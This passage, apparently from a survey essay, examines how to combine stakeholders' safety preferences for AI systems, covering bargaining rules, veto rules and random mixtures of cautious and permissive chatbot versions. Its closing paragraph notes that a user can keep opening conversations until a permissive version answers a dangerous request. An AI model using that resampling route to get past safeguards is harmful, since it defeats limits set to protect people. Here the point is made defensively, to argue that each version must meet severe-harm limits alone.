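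Barrett and Schmidt oppose avoiding the problem by excluding, as unreasonable, anyone who discounts animals, because those people might be right. They conclude that public justification should carry considerable weight, but that high enough moral stakes outweigh it. Public justification should count for more when more people object or their objections are stronger.

Treating public disagreement as uncertainty can miss that an objection is a claim by someone affected as well as evidence about the right choice. Suppose 1,000 residents oppose specification A because they have all read the same engineer's article. Their objections may be little more evidence against A than a single objection would be, since they all depend on the same source. They are still 1,000 separate claims, because A affects each resident. If the article turns out to be mistaken, the objections no longer count as evidence,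 but the residents are still entitled to a say in what happens to their homes.

Barrett and Schmidt discuss coercive laws, so applying their argument to an AI developer is an inference. It seems strongest where people can't opt out. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's rules can usually stop using it, but a household below a dam can't choose its own flood margin. In cases like the dam, the designers should at least publish the proposed specification, explain how they reached it, and let people object before it takes effect.

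### Stakeholders who are unsure themselves

So far we have assumed that each stakeholder has settled preferences. But a resident may be unsure whether the fish in the river matter morally, or how much people today owe to future generations. A designer then has to combine each person's own conflicting views as well as the preferences of different people, and the order of these two steps can affect the result.

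Suppose each person gives equal credence to the same two theories, and everyone agrees on a common scale for them. Option X is worth 10 on one theory and 1 on the other, while option Y is worth 5 on both. If each person maximises expected choiceworthiness, everyone prefers X, which has an expected value of 5.5 compared with 5 for Y. A designer who combines people's final preferences will choose X.

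Now suppose the designer ignores those final preferences and pools the theories, giving each half the weight. Under the Nash rule, with a disagreement point of (0, 0) and no lotteries, Y wins because 5 × 5 is more than 10 × 1. The designer has overruled everyone's preference for X to accommodate theories that people were unsure about. With a weighted sum, X wins whether the designer pools the theories or uses people's final preferences.

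This is a good reason to settle each person's uncertainty first. If that step respects agreement among a person's theories, and the next step respects agreement among people, the whole procedure respects both.

However, final preferences can hide widespread doubts. Suppose each of 1,000 stakeholders has 5% credence that the fish matter and follows the theory they find most credible. The fish then get no votes, but a moral parliament based on the stakeholders' pooled credences would give the fish 50 of its 1,000 delegates. Barrett and Schmidt suspect that many people do follow their favourite theory, and they don't want to treat such people as unreasonable.

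A designer could ask people what they want and how sure they are. If nearly everyone has some doubt about harming the fish, the designer can point this out and let people reconsider. This leaves the decision to the stakeholders, whereas a designer who silently added weight for the fish would be taking it from them.

A method can also overrule everyone if its weights change from one option to another. This can happen when Szabo and Modgil reduce the weight of theories whose evaluations are unreliable. They prove that a broad class of such methods violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to respect any preference that every theory shares.

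The proof needs two conditions. First, if any theory scores one option higher than some other theory scores another option, the method must be able to rank the higher-scored option first under suitable weights. Second, the adjustments must be able to produce any set of weights for each option separately. Maximising expected choiceworthiness meets the first condition, and both adjustment rules that Szabo and Modgil consider meet the second.

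In one example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded hospital has very little computing power. Act utilitarianism evaluates each action by its consequences. Under two-level utilitarianism, an agent normally follows simple rules and calculates consequences only when no rule applies.

| | Saving the insulin: weight | Saving the insulin: value | Saving the patient: weight | Saving the patient: value |
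|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The weights start at 0.6 and 0.4. Evaluating saving the insulin takes difficult calculations under both theories, so the adjustment cuts both weights equally, and rescaling returns them to their original values. For saving the patient, the two-level theory has a simple rule, so only act utilitarianism loses weight. As a result, the robot saves the patient, even though both theories rank saving the insulin higher. With the original weights for both options, saving the insulin would have scored 2.2 and saving the patient 1.2.

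A designer could make the same mistake with stakeholders by giving extra weight to whichever group an option affects most. Suppose specification P is worth 0.3 to the operators and 0.8 to the residents, while Q is worth 0.2 and 0.7. If P mainly affects power contracts, the designer might give the operators 80% of the weight when scoring it, for a total of 0.4. If Q mainly affects flood walls, the designer might give the residents 80%, for a total of 0.6. Q then wins, even though both groups prefer P.

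Szabo and Modgil defend such results on the grounds that some evaluations are unreliable, but this defence doesn't apply when the operators and residents both know what they want. The designer can still give the residents more weight in decisions about floods, but should use the same weights for every option in a given decision.

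## Acceptance thresholds in place of utilities

A resident may not know whether specification B is worth 0.6 or 0.7 to her, yet know the highest flood risk she would accept. Several works from 2026 use this kind of knowledge by having stakeholders state the minimum they will accept, or only answer yes or no to concrete proposals.

AI companies already use limits in this way. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the best current practice is to compare a system's capabilities with preset thresholds, often without the safety margin that regulatory documents require. The paper also describes methods for judging a system's overall risk as underdeveloped. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) write that companies' published thresholds differ substantially, which makes them hard for outsiders to compare.

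### ARIA's call and what became of it

In October 2024, ARIA invited proposals for "quantitative bargaining solutions" that could deal with "irreconcilable differences" in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences. The call offered £3.4 million for projects of up to 18 months on this and other problems. Markus Brill leads one of the six teams ARIA chose. His project uses social choice theory to combine people's safety preferences, and it produced three of the papers below.

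By the time ARIA rewrote its programme thesis in May 2026, it had cancelled the machine-learning strand, moved that strand's £18 million into tooling, and made cybersecurity the first field of application. The work on stakeholders continued, and the new thesis still lists bargaining solutions among the open problems. It now also mentions cases where information about people's preferences is partial or uncertain. Existing contracts in the tooling area, which includes this work, did not change, but ARIA has already committed all the tooling money, and the programme ends in late 2027. The thesis's account of the stakeholder work doesn't mention the £1 million second phase, on societal impact, that the 2024 call had planned for late 2026.

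Losing a place to try the methods out is probably the greater loss. ARIA dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, such as protecting the code on Android phones. People mostly agree that a phone's code should be secure, but they disagree about how full to keep a reservoir. The papers below offer theorems, simulations and tests on existing datasets, but no trial with stakeholders who disagree about a real system.

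### Which options to permit at all

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should tolerate, and leave the choice among those for later. Each voter scores every option and marks the ones she consents to. The result is a list of permitted options, which may be empty or include every option.

The simplest rule permits an option if some fixed share of voters, say half, consent to it. Dong and colleagues prove that such rules are the only ones that judge each option independently of the others and meet a few mild conditions, such as treating all voters alike. But counting votes treats scattered, mild objections the same as the shared objection of a group with a great deal to lose. Suppose 80 of the reservoir's 100 stakeholders mainly want cheap power and the other 20 live beside the river. If the 80 consent to specification A,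 it passes the one-half threshold even if all 20 residents object.

To protect such groups, Dong and colleagues adapt a veto rule from the economist Hervé Moulin. A group can block an option only if none of its members consents to it and they all rank it near the bottom. How near depends on the size of the group. Under the version they prefer, the approval-weighted veto core, a group blocks an option if

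(members of the group) ÷ (voters who consent to the option) > share of options that the group does not unanimously rank above it

If there are five specifications and every resident ranks A last, the left side is 20/80 = 0.25 and the right side is 1/5 = 0.2, so the residents can block A. They can't block their second-worst specification if the other 80 consent to it, because the right side is then 2/5. In general, a group of s voters out of n can be sure of blocking a fraction s/(n − s) of the options. This fraction is close to the group's share of the voters when the group is small, and reaches 1 when the group is half the voters. A further test removes inferior options by keeping only those with unanimous consent, if there are any.

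Dong and colleagues tried the rules on five collections of data. In one, people had ranked four AI responses to each of 319 ethical prompts and could flag any response as unacceptable. In 50 cases, the majority rule permitted a response that a proportional veto would have blocked. In 52, the proportional veto, used by itself, permitted a response that fewer than half the voters accepted. The theorems guarantee that the approval-weighted rule does neither, so the useful finding is how often the simpler rules fail on real judgements. Nobody in these data was voting to win a veto, and Dong and colleagues assume that voters are honest.

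The veto also depends on the list of options. Suppose someone adds a sixth specification that every resident finds worse than A. A is now second-worst out of six, the right side rises to 2/6, and the residents lose their veto. Specification D distorted the normalised sums in much the same way. One remedy, which Dong and colleagues' definitions allow, is to measure a group's veto over the space of all possible policies instead of a list. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) had already used volumes of such a space to adapt voting rules to AI systems. Nobody can add an option to a space that already contains every policy, but someone still has to decide how to measure its volume.

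### A mixture that everyone accepts

A developer with several versions of a system can send each conversation to one at random, as companies do when they test changes. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) gives an example with two versions of a chatbot.

| Version | Harmful replies to risky prompts | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.1% | 15% |
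| Permissive | 0.9% | 3% |

A safety team will accept harmful replies to at most 0.5% of risky prompts, and a customer will accept refusals of at most 10% of harmless requests. Each version breaks one of these limits. But if 55% of conversations go to the cautious version, the rates are

0.55 × 0.1% + 0.45 × 0.9% = 0.46% harmful replies

0.55 × 15% + 0.45 × 3% = 9.6% refusals

and both stakeholders accept. Any cautious share from 50% to 7/12, or about 58.3%, would do.

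Each stakeholder judged the mixture on a single scale of its own, so nobody had to say how many refusals are as bad as one harmful reply. Nobody had to find a common unit either, which causes so much trouble for weighted sums. A household that can't put a number on its preferences can still take part if it can say whether it would accept a proposal.

The developer may not know the limits either. A customer may want to keep its test data private, and a regulator's standard may exist only as legal text. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) shows how to find an acceptable mixture from yes-or-no answers alone. Suppose the customer accepts the permissive version and rejects the cautious one, so its limit lies between them. The developer proposes a cautious share of 50% (yes), then 75% (no), then 62.5% (no), and so on. Ten questions narrow the limit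 down to about a tenth of a percentage point. With m versions, the developer can learn all it needs to know about which mixtures a stakeholder accepts from at most m − 1 such searches. This works because a mixture's rate is a weighted average of the versions' rates, so a flat boundary separates the mixtures a stakeholder accepts from those it rejects.

When there are many stakeholders, the developer proposes a mixture and looks for someone who rejects it. It then finds that stakeholder's boundary, moves to a mixture that respects every boundary found so far, and asks again. The process ends when everyone accepts or when the boundaries leave no mixture. For n stakeholders, the number of questions grows at worst in proportion to

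n² + n·m·log(1/ε)

where ε is the precision of the stakeholders' scores and limits. A randomised variant finds far fewer boundaries when stakeholders greatly outnumber versions. The number of questions must still grow with the number of stakeholders, because anyone the developer hasn't asked might refuse.

Choo and colleagues treat learning that no acceptable mixture exists as a reason to build a better version rather than keep searching. If the reservoir's designers had only A and C, and each side insisted on a utility of at least 0.6, no lottery would satisfy both. The designers would then know they needed something like B.

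The opposite problem is having too many acceptable mixtures. Suppose B is available and each side insists on only 0.5. Both sides then accept B, as well as any lottery that assigns at least a 5/7 chance to B and the rest to either A or C. The operators' utility could be anywhere from 0.5 to about 0.79. Unanimous acceptance doesn't determine which of these options to use, but the Nash rule, with each side's minimum as the fallback, would choose B. Thresholds can therefore narrow the options without removing the need for a bargaining rule.

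### A third limit

Now suppose a regulator caps harmful replies at 0.3%. At least 75% of conversations must then go to the cautious version, but the customer allows at most 58.3%. No mixture satisfies all three stakeholders, so the developer must run one that at least one of them finds unacceptable.

| Cautious share | Harmful replies | Refusals | Rejected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% | 3% | Safety team, regulator |
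| 55% | 0.46% | 9.6% | Regulator |
| 66.7% | 0.37% | 11% | Customer, regulator |
| 75% | 0.3% | 12% | Customer |
| 100% | 0.1% | 15% | Customer |

One response is to minimise the number of stakeholders who reject the mixture. Teh and Goldberg (2026) study this rule in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, partly because a small total violation can still leave many people just short of their limits. In the chatbot example, the rule produces a tie, because only the regulator rejects a cautious share of 55% and only the customer rejects 75%. If a second customer with the same limit registered, the rule would favour the customers. The result therefore depends on how many parties register, as it did when every group at the reservoir had equal weight.

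The rule in effect applies My Favourite Option to people, and it ignores stakes in the same way. Cautious shares of 75% and 100% are equally good by this measure, although the customer faces a refusal rate of 12% under the first and 15% under the second.

Minimizing rejections is also computationally hard. Teh and Goldberg prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the fewest possible rejections in every case, even if the developer knows everyone's limits. With only a handful of versions, a computer can find a best mixture by checking every corner where boundaries meet, because at least one best mixture always lies at such a corner.

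### Measuring how far a mixture falls short

The alternative in Teh and Goldberg's paper on acceptable lotteries is to measure each stakeholder's violation and combine the results. This requires comparing shortfalls in different units, so the common scale is needed after all. Their measure is

violation = shortfall from the limit ÷ spread of the stakeholder's scores across the versions

The spread is the square root of the summed squared distances from the average score. Geometrically, the violation is the distance from the mixture to the stakeholder's boundary. The developer combines the violations by raising each to a power p, averaging them, and taking the p-th root. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, and a larger p gives more weight to the largest violations. In one simulation, moving from p = 1 to the limit where only the largest violation counts cut the largest violation from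 0.391 to 0.225 but raised the average violation from 0.047 to 0.066.

In the chatbot example, the spread is about 8.5 percentage points for refusals and 0.57 for harmful replies, so one point of harmful replies counts as much as about 15 points of refusals. This rate comes from the difference between the two versions the developer happened to build, and no stakeholder proposed it.

For any p above 1, the best mixture has a cautious share of two-thirds, halfway between the customer's limit of 7/12 and the regulator's limit of 3/4. (With p = 1, every share between the two limits ties.) Both the customer and the regulator reject this compromise. It makes sense if missing a limit by a little is much better than missing it by a lot. But if the regulator fines any company over 0.3%, the developer pays the fine and still annoys the customer.

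Dividing by the spread is variance normalisation over the versions on the list, so it has the weakness that specification D exposed. Suppose the developer adds a botched version that refuses 60% of harmless requests and gives harmful replies to 0.5% of risky prompts. The cautious version is better on both counts, so the best mixture never uses the botched one. But adding the botched version makes the customer's spread five times as large and leaves the regulator's unchanged. With p = 2, the best cautious share rises from 66.7% to about 74.4%, and refusals rise from 11% to 11.9%. This calculation is an inference from Teh and Goldberg's definition. The regulator, or anyone else who wanted fewer harmful replies, would have a reason to keep the botched version on the list.

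A developer can't measure some stakeholders' violations from yes-or-no answers, however many questions it asks. Suppose there are three versions, and a stakeholder accepts the first but rejects any mixture with even a trace of the others, much as a moral theory with an absolute prohibition would. The developer can't tell from its answers whether the second version is slightly or much worse than the third. Teh and Goldberg assume the largest violation that fits the answers, and prove that no method could do better by more than a constant factor.

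Teh and Goldberg conclude that requirements which must hold without exception should be constraints on the mixture, not terms in the sum. That seems right. In the example, if the regulator's cap is law, the developer must use a cautious share of at least 75%, and the best permitted share for the customer is exactly 75%.

The developer might do better still by giving different people different mixtures. *Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback* (2026) treats the choice of a small set of AI systems as an election with several winners, and a developer with such a set could match versions to users. If the customer accounts for half of all conversations and the regulator's cap applies to the overall average, the developer could give the customer a cautious share of 58.3% and everyone else 91.7%. The average would be 75%, and all three limits would hold. However, other users,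 who took no part in the bargaining, would see a refusal rate of 14%.

### Whom to ask

A company with a million customers can't question them all. Both of Teh and Goldberg's papers show that if it picks people at random, the number it must ask for a given accuracy doesn't depend on how many there are. For the rule that counts rejections, with k people sampled, m versions and a chance δ of failure, the number of rejections beyond the minimum is at most

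8n × √((m·ln(2ek/m) + ln(8/δ)) / k)

where e is about 2.718. With three versions, being 95% sure of staying within 10% of the population requires a sample of about 285,000. The simulations were much kinder. In populations of 500, a random sample of 120 led to fewer than 10 extra rejections on average. The formula covers the worst case and the simulations cover invented people, so neither says much about how many real customers a company would have to ask.

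The result about fixed panels is more useful. With three or more versions, a developer who follows a fixed rule for whom to ask can't guarantee that anyone outside the panel will accept its choice, however many questions it asks the panel. To see why, suppose everyone on the panel accepts any mixture of the first two versions and rejects anything that includes the others. If the developer chooses purely the first version, the people outside the panel may accept only the second. If it chooses any other mixture of the two, they may accept only the first. Either way, everyone outside the panel rejects the choice, although one of the first two versions would have been acceptable to everyone.

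Such populations are rare in practice, but a company that always consults its own safety team and its largest customers is relying on everyone else to resemble them. Choosing some of the panel at random is an easy precaution.

The developer also has to decide how many questions to ask each person. Teh and Goldberg simulated the distance method with 1,000 stakeholders in conflicting groups, ten versions and a budget of 3,200 questions. Finding one person's exact boundary took up to 109 questions. Of the splits they tried, asking 80 people 40 questions each and accepting rough estimates worked best. Even 40 questions per person is a lot if each answer requires a safety review.

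### Setting the limits by vote

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) suggest that stakeholders should not each keep their own limits but agree, before development begins, on shared limits that the finished system must meet to be deployed. They propose two votes for each intended use. In the first, stakeholders elect a small set of measures, such as bias or error rates, by a method that represents each group fairly. In the second, each stakeholder names a limit for each measure, and the median becomes the binding limit. The paper is conceptual and reports no trial.

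The median always produces a limit, and one stakeholder with an extreme demand can't move it far. In the chatbot example, suppose each stakeholder would accept the worse version's rate on the measure it cares less about. The proposed limits on harmful replies are then 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.9%, with a median of 0.5%. The limits on refusals are 10%, 15% and 15%, with a median of 15%. Any cautious share of 50% or more meets both median limits, which resolves the deadlock.

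The vote overruled the regulator on harmful replies and the customer on refusals, the one issue each cared about. A median weighs every vote equally, regardless of who bears the harm. When a limit protects a few people from serious harm, letting others outvote them defeats its purpose, and the veto that Dong and colleagues give to small groups would work better. Choosing the measures and the limits separately also misses trades, since a customer might accept more refusals in return for a say over some other measure. Bachmann and colleagues know of no method for choosing both together and call this an open problem.

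### Vetoes, false refusals and unsafe versions

Under unanimity, every threshold is a veto, whatever the stakeholder's weight. Choo and colleagues note that people often judge a proposal against the system already in use. If the reservoir already runs under C, the residents would then accept only C, which recreates the status quo veto. Asking for thresholds slightly hides this problem, because a stated minimum sounds like a fact about the stakeholder but may be an opening bid.

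A stakeholder can also gain by refusing things it would accept. Before the regulator arrives, the customer could claim to accept at most 9% refusals, when its true limit is 10%. The only acceptable mixture would then be a cautious share of 50%, which gives the customer 9% refusals. Exaggerating is risky under unanimity, because a claim of 8% would leave no acceptable mixture at all. Minimising the combined violations removes that risk. With the regulator present and any p above 1, a customer who claims 8% moves the best cautious share from 66.7% to 58.3%, and refusals fall to exactly its true limit of 10%. The regulator could exaggerate in reply. Repeating each question corrects random mistakes, as Teh and Goldberg show, but a lying stakeholder will give the same answer every time. Automated tests with a published pass mark would leave less room for lying than a private yes or no.

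The objection to lotteries over safety specifications is weaker here. A coin toss between two specifications can leave a town under the worse one for years, but a chatbot handles so many conversations that its daily rate of harmful replies is close to 0.46%. Limiting the average is reasonable when harms are frequent and minor.

The average is less reassuring when someone is trying to cause harm. If a dangerous request succeeds only with the permissive version, a user who starts five new conversations has a 95% chance of reaching that version at least once. The safety team approved a mixture on the assumption that risky prompts arrive at random, but this user can keep trying. For severe harms, each version therefore has to meet the limit by itself before a developer includes it in a mixture.
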